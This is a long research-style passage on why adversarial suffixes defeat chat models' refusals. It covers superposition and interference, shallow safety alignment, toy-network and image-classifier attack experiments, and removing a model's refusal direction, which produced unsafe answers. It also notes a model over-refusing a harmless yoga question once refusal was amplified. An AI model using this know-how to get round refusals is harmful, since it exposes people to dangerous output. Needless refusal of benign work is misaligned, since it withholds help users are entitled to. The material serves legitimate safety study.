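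Projection can handle more active features when an attacker doesn't choose them. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws all the directions at random. A width proportional to k × log m is then enough for accurate readings with high probability. With a width of 4,096, 100,000 features and no noise, his bound guarantees at most a 1% chance that any reading is off by 1 or more, as long as no more than about 120 features are active, at strengths up to 1. In the illustration, fewer than 20 features were enough for an error of that size, because the attacker picked them after seeing the directions. A suffix search on an open model makes this kind of choice indirectly, since it keeps the edits that move the output toward what the attacker wants.

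How exposed a language model is therefore depends partly on how its layers read features. Each layer begins with linear maps, which favours simple projection. But Vompa cites work proving that transformers, the type of network used in language models, can carry out the more robust iterative decoding. No decoder can recover the features once too many are active. For example, the three arrows sum to zero when they are equally strong. A string could therefore activate a sparse combination of features that projection decodes wrongly, or so many features that the sparsity on which all the guarantees depend no longer holds.

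The theory may also explain why an attack that works on one model can work on another. Rotating all of a model's feature directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two models can have quite different activations but identical interference. Stevinson and colleagues prove that when this happens in linear networks, the same input changes are the most effective against both models. They suggest that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps because correlations in the data constrain how the features are arranged.

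The evidence on transfer between chat models only partly fits this. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, which had very similar training. Their different widths could explain this by producing different overlaps, but that would make it surprising that suffixes from small Vicuna and Guanaco models worked on commercial models that were presumably much larger.

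### What the arithmetic leaves out

An attacker who types text can't switch on features one by one, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Each token activates many features, and those that lower the refusal reading are partly cancelled by others that raise it. If each token activated 50 random features at strength 1, a typical token would shift the reading by only 0.11, but the best of more than 128,000 available tokens for the attacker would lower it by almost 0.5.

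The features also have to reach the post-instruction tokens through attention, which averages over positions because its weights sum to one. Twenty opposed tokens therefore don't have twenty times the effect of one. The effect could still build up across the many attention components in a model's layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can be exploited again. The formula covers only a single activation, so it can't estimate how large this build-up would be.

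Layers in current language models usually rescale the activation to a fixed length before they use it. Vompa points out that this multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged, but rescaling can still change a decision that depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose the activation in the illustration started with refusal at strength 2 and 20 other features at strength 1. Adding 100 features in random directions would make it about 2.3 times as long. Scaling it back to its old length would reduce the refusal reading from 2 to about 0.88, which is below the threshold, even though the new features did not oppose refusal on balance.

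Dilution of this kind requires many active features but no coordinated overlap. Random strings rarely defeat refusals, so dilution probably isn't the main cause unless successful suffixes activate far more features than random text does. Dilution would also have no effect in a model that compares refusal with a competing feature, because rescaling shrinks both readings equally.

The most serious difficulty for the interference explanation is that a suffix doesn't have to be a small change. Much of the appeal of interference is that it explains how attacks on images, which have to be too small for a person to notice, can have large effects. But a suffix is plainly visible, and 20 tokens of text can switch on strong features that bear directly on the answer, as the suffix that made Llama 2 answer in lists probably did.

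Stevinson and colleagues write that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and that superposition may matter less in networks with capacity to spare. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but don't claim that it is necessary. Elhage and colleagues, who first drew the connection, were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains, and noted that other compelling theories did not need it.

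### Why the change is sudden

The refusal reading can fall gradually as a search improves a string, yet the answer switches from a refusal to detailed compliance. This is partly because the answer has to begin with one particular word. Suppose there are only two possible openings, one refusing and one agreeing. If the refusal scores 2 points higher, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives it 88%, and if it scores 2 points lower, 12%. Software that always picks the most probable token switches from refusing to agreeing as soon as the agreeing opening scores higher.

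A response that begins as a refusal or an answer usually continues that way, so a small difference at the first token can determine several hundred later ones.

Safety training makes this dependence on the opening stronger. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then gave the pretrained model, which had received no safety training, the first words of a refusal to continue. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of its answers harmful without these words and between 2.1% and 16.4% with them, depending on the phrase. For Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Pretraining alone had taught both models to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing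 the first few words.

Qi and colleagues found signs that it works this way. They compared the chat and pretrained models' predictions at each token of harmful answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. When they gave the chat models the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer.

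Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then change course. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that a low score would discourage. They call the result shallow safety alignment. It explains why a suffix search that aims only for an agreeable opening so often gets a harmful answer after it.

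Shallowness comes from the training method, and developers can change it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The model's difference from the pretrained model then extended further into the answer, and it resisted several attacks better, including adversarial suffixes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with a standard preference method in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly on average, and the models were harder to steer by supplying the opening of the answer. In a model trained this way, a suffix would have to keep acting after the first words of the answer.

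A model can also retain information about harm while it writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at points partway through harmful answers. The activations at these tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. The activations at the answer's own last token gave a much weaker signal.

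How fragile a string is also depends on how far below the threshold it pushes the refusal reading. In the illustration, if 20 tokens each contribute five of the 100 opposed features, deleting one token raises the reading from 0.44 to 0.52, and the string still works. If the reading had started at 0.95, the same deletion would raise it to 1.03, and the model would refuse. A search that stops at the first success would tend to find strings that push the reading only just below the threshold, so fragility is evidence against interference only for strings that push it well below.

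### The rival explanations

Shallow training explains why the opening matters so much, but not how a string changes it. For that step it helps to divide the change in the refusal reading into parts:

change in refusal reading = change in refusal's own strength + contributions from features that bear on compliance + contributions from unrelated features

If the interference hypothesis is right, most of the change comes from the unrelated features. The other explanations either attribute it to one of the other two parts or don't depend on dividing it into features.

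**Genuine but brittle features.** In 2019 Ilyas and others proposed that image classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. By the same reasoning, a suffix may work by activating features that accompanied compliant answers in the training data. The list suffix may be an example. A string that looks like nonsense to a person may contain several such cues.

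The boundary between this explanation and interference is blurry. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Refusals are seldom numbered lists, so a model might store "list" roughly opposite to "refusal", and activating one would then lower the reading of the other. This fits the formula for interference, even though the two features are related. A workable way to separate the two explanations is to test whether the feature predicts compliance in ordinary text.

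Stevinson and colleagues think a feature's brittleness depends on geometry. In their view, the same feature could be robust if its direction were at right angles to the directions that decide the output, and brittle if it overlapped with them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* goes further and argues that even the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and others fits the interference account.

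**Attention drawn away from the request.** A suffix competes with the request for the attention of the post-instruction tokens. Suppose these tokens give 30% of their attention to the harmful words, a suffix cuts this to 15%, and refusal's own strength is proportional to that share. The strength then falls from 2 to 1, even without feature overlap. Arditi and colleagues saw attention move from the request to the suffix in one small model. Any added text takes some attention, so this explanation holds only if successful strings take more than random ones of the same length.

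**Safety training that generalises poorly.** One of two hypotheses about jailbreaks in general in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is mismatched generalisation, which holds that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. These could include a request followed by garbled text. But random suffixes are just as foreign to safety training and seldom work, so an adversarial suffix must also do something specific.

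Their other hypothesis, competing objectives, is that a prompt can make the model's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. This applies most directly to suffixes that contain fragments of an instruction to begin the reply agreeably. Under this hypothesis, the cause lies in features related to compliance, although the plain English version of the instruction worked far less often than the suffixes did.

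Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models will not solve either problem, because scale does not remove the conflict between objectives and may widen the gap between what a model can do and what safety training covers. If interference explains the attack, however, wider activations would make it harder by reducing the typical overlap between features, unless the model used the extra room to store more features.

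**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and others argued in 2015 that networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny changes add up. This argument does not require features to overlap. Suppose a model reads a feature by projecting a 4,096-dimensional activation onto a direction of length one, whose entries are each about 1/64 in size. Shifting every entry of the activation by 1/64, each in the direction that reduces the reading, lowers it by 4,096 × 1/64 × 1/64, or about 1. Stevinson and colleagues agree that linearity makes such attacks possible, but add that superposition determines which inputs can produce the change. Linearity is a weaker explanation for text than for images because replacing a token is a large jump, and a linear approximation may not hold over that distance.

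Several of these explanations can apply to the same string. Shallow training is compatible with all of them, because it concerns what happens after the opening of the reply has changed. Interference assumes a roughly linear readout, so it is a more specific version of the linearity argument. The effects could also add up. For example, a suffix could lower refusal's own strength from 2 to 1.4 by drawing attention away, then take off another 0.5 through unrelated features, when neither effect alone would be enough to stop the refusal. Poor generalisation might explain why training never corrected either weakness.

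The disagreement is over how much each part contributes, which may differ between models and between strings found on the same model.

### Predictions that would separate them

To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to measure each part of the refusal reading, which is difficult with present tools. Vompa notes that standard sparse autoencoders read features by projection followed by a simple nonlinearity, so they are subject to the same interference as the layers they describe. In the illustration, an autoencoder that read refusal along the same direction would report 0.44, or zero if its own threshold were higher, even though the true strength was still 2. The result would look exactly as if the model had stopped representing refusal. An inactive refusal entry could therefore result from interference or from a loss of attention, and a researcher would need the other measurements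 to tell which.

Counting active features requires a baseline of random text of the same length, because any strange string might activate many features. It also requires an autoencoder that lets the count vary, because some types fix it in advance. The small-activation test sets weak features to zero and leaves strong ones in place. It would miss interference from a few strongly active features with unusually large overlaps, so a negative result would be evidence against only the version of the hypothesis in which many small effects add up.

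The table lists what each explanation predicts for a successful suffix. Shallow training has no row because it doesn't predict which features change the opening.

| Explanation | Active-feature count | Meaning of the features switched on | Dependence on measured overlap | Transfer between models | Removing small activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Clearly higher than with random text, if many small effects add up | Mostly unrelated to the request, to refusal and to compliance | Success rises with the summed overlap against the refusal readout | Follows similarity of overlaps | Refusal returns, if many small effects caused the change |
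| Genuine but brittle features | No rise needed | Cues that go with compliant answers in ordinary text | None beyond that of features with a real link to compliance | Follows similarity of training data, even where overlaps differ | Little effect if the cues are strongly active |
| Attention drawn away | No rise needed | No particular meaning; refusal's own strength falls | None | Follows similarity in how models distribute attention | Little effect; restoring attention to the request brings refusal back |
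| Poorly generalising safety training | No rise needed | Signs of an unfamiliar kind of input, or of a conflicting instruction | None | Follows gaps that the models' safety training has in common | Little effect |
| Local linearity alone | No prediction | No particular meaning | Depends on alignment with the refusal readout, even if no features overlap | Follows similarity of readouts | No prediction |

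## Experiments where the features are known: small networks and image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a chat model. In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features themselves, and in an image classifier they can at least read off the direction the network uses to score each class. Most of the direct evidence on superposition and attacks comes from these two settings.

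The attacks in these experiments use slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples, rather than strings. The alteration makes a network give a wrong answer, even though the right answer hasn't changed. In an image, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers limit the size of the change and search for the most damaging one within that limit.

### Vulnerability and superposition in toy networks

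Elhage and colleagues tested the connection in the toy networks that they had built to study superposition. Such a network receives a list of feature strengths, x, squeezes it into a smaller number of hidden units, h, and tries to reproduce the original list:

h = W x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, so the weight connecting input j to output i is the overlap between directions i and j. Without superposition, the weights into the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so an attacker can change that output only through the first input. With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small, so the attacker can also use the other inputs.

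The overlaps determine the size of the attacker's advantage. The most effective change of a given size moves each input in proportion to its weight, and it shifts the output by the size of the change times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For three arrows 120 degrees apart, the weights are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Their squares add up to 1.5, so the output moves √1.5, or about 1.22, times as far as it would without superposition. When directions of length one are spread evenly over a space, the squares add up to the number of features per dimension. With five features per dimension, and ignoring the ReLU, an attack moves an output about 2.2 times as far, and the squared error is five times as large.

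Elhage and colleagues trained networks on increasingly sparse data, which led the networks to store more features, and then tested them with adversarial changes to the input of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily remove the weakness, because the best network for sparse data uses superposition even with unlimited data.

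Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to extend this to real networks, but they listed what one could predict if superposition explained all vulnerability to attacks. Networks that resist attacks should perform worse, because they have to give up features, and they should be easier to interpret. Attacks should transfer between networks if correlations in the data largely determine how features are arranged. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input's length, and they did not pursue the idea.

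Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* in August 2025. They trained networks to represent 100 features in 20 hidden units at 30 levels of sparsity, from data in which every feature was always active to data in which each was active 10% of the time. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, and its correlation with features per dimension was about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

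With a more conventional attack, vulnerability dipped at the point where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, which are pairs of features that point in exactly opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the ReLU may be responsible. When one feature of a pair is active, its partner gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the pair produces no false positives.

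That protection, like a negative bias, would not help preserve a refusal, because the attacker wants to lower the refusal feature's reading. An arrangement that looks robust in the toy network could therefore leave refusal unusually exposed to the feature opposite it.

### Training networks to resist attacks

Making the data sparser changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, so the rise in vulnerability might partly come from the inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect any bias from the inputs to lower vulnerability instead, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. Their second experiment is a better control because it keeps the sparsity of the data fixed and changes the training.

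Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than the first set and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. The ordinary network activated more features under attack than on clean inputs, while the robust one activated about the same number.

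Robust networks often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are more vulnerable than others, even when the total amount of superposition is the same. If they are right, knowing which features overlap with a chat model's refusal readout would be more informative about refusal than knowing how many features the model has in total.

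Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition and robustness control each other in toy networks. Their claim that robustness controls superposition supports the interference hypothesis less than it seems to, because adversarial training could make a network robust in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) offers a possible explanation. He used the same design of 100 features in 20 units, but made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. He concludes that adversarial training discards brittle features, so the network has fewer features to store and less need for superposition.

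Elimadi's set-up makes this result almost inevitable. Attacks could be up to 10% of the average input's length, or a little over 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack can therefore completely mask every weak feature, so representing them does little to improve a network's performance. He also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently makes a network drop more features. Still, the experiment shows that superposition can fall because a network has stopped using brittle features. A fall in superposition after adversarial training therefore does not by itself show that interference caused the original weakness.

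### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues ran a more specific test. If attacks exploit interference, someone who knows how the features overlap should be able to predict what an attack will look like. They first released their paper in October 2025 and revised it in June 2026 for the machine learning conference ICML.

In their artificial task, each class has its own inputs that count as evidence for it, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses all the inputs into a few hidden dimensions and then scores each class. The researchers can recompute the right answer after any change to the inputs, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer.

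Suppose an attacker wants the network to choose class t over class s. Let v(i) be the direction in which the network stores input i, and w(c) the direction along which it reads class c. If the attacker adds δ(i) to each input i, the lead of t over s grows by

the sum, over every input i, of δ(i) × overlap of v(i) with [w(t) − w(s)]

For a fixed overall size of δ, this sum is largest when each δ(i) is proportional to the overlap that multiplies it, which is the rule for linear networks mentioned earlier (Proposition 1 in the paper). The best attack therefore also changes evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with the difference between w(t) and w(s).

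An example from the paper has three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Both arrangements compress three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression does not determine the attack's effects.

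Stevinson and colleagues then searched for attacks without using the formula and compared them with the formula's predictions. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, against 0.00 for random changes. Adding a ReLU made little difference, but the type of search mattered more. In a separate test with 90 classes, the similarity was 0.97 for the standard search, which follows the slope of the network's error, 0.79 for one that only estimates the slope, and 0.55 for one that does not use the slope.

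The close match alone is not evidence of superposition, because Proposition 1 also holds in a linear network whose features do not overlap. Independent researchers repeated the experiments in 2026 and found that attacks matched the formula even when the network had as many dimensions as classes, although these attacks failed to change the network's answer. The stronger evidence therefore comes from when attacks succeed.

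When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any attack size they tested. The network had learned to represent the classes at right angles to each other, so any input change that altered its answer also altered the correct answer. In another experiment, they forced one class to be at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

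They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives robust accuracy (the percentage of inputs a network still classifies correctly under attack) for the original study and the independent replication.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
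| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls in every column as compression increases. Adding classes also gives a network more ways to be wrong, which could explain part of the fall but not most of it. In the original study, robust accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. In the replication, it was 97.3% and 50.4%.

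The replicators trained their networks for four times as long, which they think made the two-dimensional networks more robust. They also used a stronger attack, with random starting points and several restarts, which the paper describes but the released code lacks. The replication gives weaker support to a secondary claim by Stevinson and colleagues, that wider networks are more robust at the same level of compression. The effect is clear only at four classes per dimension.

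### Why attacks transfer between toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether training produces overlaps similar enough for attacks to transfer between networks. They trained networks from different random starting values on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind. When the inputs were independent of one another, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours tending to be active together, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

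The replication found the same order but different rates. Stevinson and colleagues expect features that are often active together to interfere little with each other. But in the replication, this happened only when the network had enough room. When space was short, such pairs collapsed onto a shared direction. Elhage and colleagues had occasionally seen something similar.

Transfer between the toy networks ranges from almost none to almost complete, depending on how tightly the data constrain the arrangement of features. This offers a reason why transfer between chat models is so uneven. However, the toy networks shared the same design and differed only in their random starting values, so these results do little to explain transfer between chat models of different sizes or designs.

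### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues ran a more realistic test on vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes tokens. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer has only two dimensions, the ten class directions must overlap heavily.

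For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed the score of every class. They compared this with the pattern that the overlaps in the final layer predict, leaving out the original class and the class the network switched to. In one example, an attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship".

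The table shows the results by width of the inserted layer, with accuracies in percent. Average overlap is the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class directions. Attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, and the corruptions were ordinary ones such as blur and noise.

| Width of inserted layer | Average overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual pattern | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
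|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

The overlaps predict the attack better when the classes overlap more. The same trend appeared in two other network designs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100 dimensions.

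Stevinson and colleagues also found a strong correlation between feature overlaps and attacks without an artificial bottleneck. They trained more vision transformers with increasing amounts of weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The penalty reduced the number of dimensions the networks used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlaps in the final layer were therefore a poor guide to the attacks at the lowest weight decay, which the bottleneck experiments also used.

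Part of the high correlation follows from algebra, because all ten scores in a two-dimensional layer depend on the same two numbers. Any change that moves the activation from "truck" towards "car" therefore has to shift the other eight scores in a fixed pattern. But the experiment does show that attacks on the pixels move the activation roughly along the predicted direction, which was not guaranteed in a network with 12 nonlinear layers.

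The accuracy under attack is a bigger problem for the interference hypothesis. It stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% while the average overlap fell by four-fifths. The networks with the most overlap were slightly less vulnerable, keeping 20% of their clean accuracy under attack, compared with 15% for those with the least. Overlap in the final layer changed the form of an attack on these networks but did not make them more vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, could still cause the vulnerability.

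Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy and accuracy under attack does not. But corrupted accuracy is always 85–87% of clean accuracy, so the narrow layer did not make networks more sensitive to corruption either. The figures do not rule out an explanation that doesn't involve superposition, from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under attack and under random corruption are two forms of the same phenomenon.

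### Measuring superposition inside image classifiers

The features in an image classifier's layers before the final one are unknown, so researchers have to rely on sparse autoencoders. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a network that stores fewer features is easier to describe with a few entries.

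They could not think of anything other than less superposition that would lower the reconstruction error, which measures how well a dictionary fits. But a robust network might also ignore fine detail in the image, so that its activations vary less and are easier to compress by any method, whether or not its features overlap.

The same study provides the closest parallel to a measurement researchers could make on suffixes. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in ResNet18 for 100,000 clean images and attacked versions of them. At the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average. Images from a single-step attack activated 128, and images from a stronger attack that takes many small steps activated 351. At the previous stage, the averages were 73, 75 and 101. In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected their graph of these results because a mistake in the plotting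 code had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

The jump from 126 to 351 is what we would expect from interference if many small effects add up, but the single-step attack hardly changes the count at that stage. Single-step attacks often fool networks that have had no special training, and if this one did, an attack can succeed without activating many more features. The repeated attack also keeps increasing the error after the classification has changed, so the extra features may reflect how far it pushes the activation rather than what was needed to change the classification. The published counts do not include images with random noise of the same size, which would show how many features any unfamiliar input activates.

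In an exploratory study of CLIP, a much larger vision model, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's dictionary captures an attack at all. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Before this, the model misclassified every attacked image. Afterwards it classified only 1–2% of them correctly at three of the four layers tested, and 11% at the last, where the reconstruction also made it misclassify 14% of the clean images. The model still classified 98% of images with random noise correctly. The reconstruction, which is built from dictionary entries, therefore preserves most of what makes the attack work, so the entries are a reasonable place to look for it, at least in images.

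The main evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, they reasoned, adversarial training should always reduce it. To test this, they estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from the share p(i) of total activation that goes to each autoencoder entry:

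effective features = exp(−sum of p(i) × log p(i))

Four entries with equal shares count as 4 features. If one entry takes 70% and the other three take 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In 100 toy networks, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known true superposition.

In real classifiers, adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some cases and reduced it in others. The number rose to as much as double in networks trained to distinguish two classes, and fell by up to 60% in those trained on ten. Very narrow networks lost features on every task, while wide ones gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later layers gained them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when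 a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is short.

This shows that robust networks don't always have less superposition. It is weaker evidence against interference as an explanation, because the measure counts features in use, not the overlaps between them. A network could add features while moving the harmful overlaps elsewhere. Gorton and Lewis had already found that networks with similar amounts of superposition can differ in robustness.

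The two studies of ResNet-18 may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used versions trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so those networks were probably short of room. A language model has to represent far more than an image classifier, so by this reasoning it would be short of room too. Adversarial training should then reduce its superposition, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most ten classes.

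### The relabelling experiment

The best-known rival explanation is that classifiers rely on genuine but brittle features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) supported it with a relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training images slightly so that a classifier assigned them to another class, then labelled them as that class. An image that people would still recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

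A person who learned from such a collection would call dogs cats, but the new classifier did far better than chance on the ordinary images. Only the small alterations connected the pictures with their new labels, so they must have contained something that real cats also have. Ilyas and colleagues took this to mean that the original classifier had responded to a genuine pattern that people do not use, rather than malfunctioned.

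Nakkiran replied the same year in the journal *Distill* with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran accepted that some adversarial examples contain useful features but claimed that others do not. If both kinds exist, the relabelling experiment cannot show which kind a particular attack produces. Li and others (2023) dispute the original conclusion more directly in the title of a later paper, *Adversarial Examples are Not Real Features*.

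Gorton and Lewis reconcile the experiment with superposition by arguing that an attack contains interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves, so a network trained on attacked images also learns something about real ones. This argument is incomplete as stated, because if an attack towards "cat" activated only features unrelated to cats, learning to associate them with "cat" would not help the network recognize real cats.

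Proposition 1 suggests how to fill the gap. In the toy networks, the evidence for the target class usually overlaps strongly with the direction of the attack, so the best attack adds some genuine evidence for the target along with changes to unrelated inputs. This evidence is too weak to change the right answer, but a new network trained on such examples could learn from it and ignore the unrelated changes. If so, the relabelling experiment shows that attacks contain some genuine evidence, but not that this evidence accounts for most of their effect. Researchers could measure how much each part contributes by repeating the experiment in a toy network, where they know which inputs belong to which class.

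The closest counterpart for text is Duan and colleagues' fine-tuning on garbled instructions. It is much weaker evidence, because random tokens worked almost as well on one model. In the studies described here, nobody trained a model on refused requests with suffixes attached and checked whether it learned anything that applies to ordinary text.

### From images to text

An attacker can change every pixel by a small, freely chosen amount, as Proposition 1 requires, but cannot adjust tokens this way. In the toy networks, attacks already resembled the formula less closely when the search had less information about the slope. A text search would probably match the formula even less closely, even if interference were the model's only weakness. A moderate correlation between a suffix's effects and the overlaps would therefore not be evidence against the hypothesis.

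All of these experiments also limited attacks to small changes. This favours spreading a change over many overlapping features, because such a change has a large effect on the output for its size. A suffix has no such limit, so an attacker has less reason to rely on many weak effects.

Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that superposition persists in the largest models, because a model with more capacity also has more concepts to represent. As evidence, they note that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models. They leave open how the overlaps between features change with scale, and whether interference governs attacks on the largest models.

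The toy result of no successes in 1,000 attempts is also less relevant to refusals than it appears. In that task, every input is evidence for some class, so once the classes stop overlapping, anything that changes the network's answer also changes the right answer. In a chat model, the format or tone of a reply can affect whether the model complies without making a harmful request acceptable. A suffix could exploit such a feature even if no two features in the model overlapped, so removing all interference would not necessarily stop suffixes from working.

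## Measurements of the refusal direction and of attention in language models

Although a chat model's features are unknown, researchers can estimate the refusal direction from the model's activations and measure how a suffix changes their component along it. They can also use attention to trace which parts of the prompt contribute to that component.

### Computing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at every layer and post-instruction token. For each combination of layer and token, they calculated

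r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Averaging cancels much of what varies between instructions, such as their exact topics, and leaves what separates the two groups. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token. The researchers tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour. They acknowledge that its meaning is unclear. It may represent "harm" or "danger", or something without a simple name.

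To add the direction, they added r to the activations at one layer. To remove it, they subtracted each activation's projection onto it, at every layer and token. If r̂ is r rescaled to length one,

x with the direction removed = x − (projection of x onto r̂) × r̂

The 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. When the direction was added, they refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5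 points.

Removing the refusal direction deletes all activation along it, including contributions from other features that overlap with it. The experiment therefore shows that refusal depends on the activation along this direction, but not which features produce it.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues compared adversarial and random suffixes on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using a single adversarial suffix that works on many requests. They tested each of the 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the answer. They took the same measurement for 128 harmless instructions as a comparison.

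The similarity was high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

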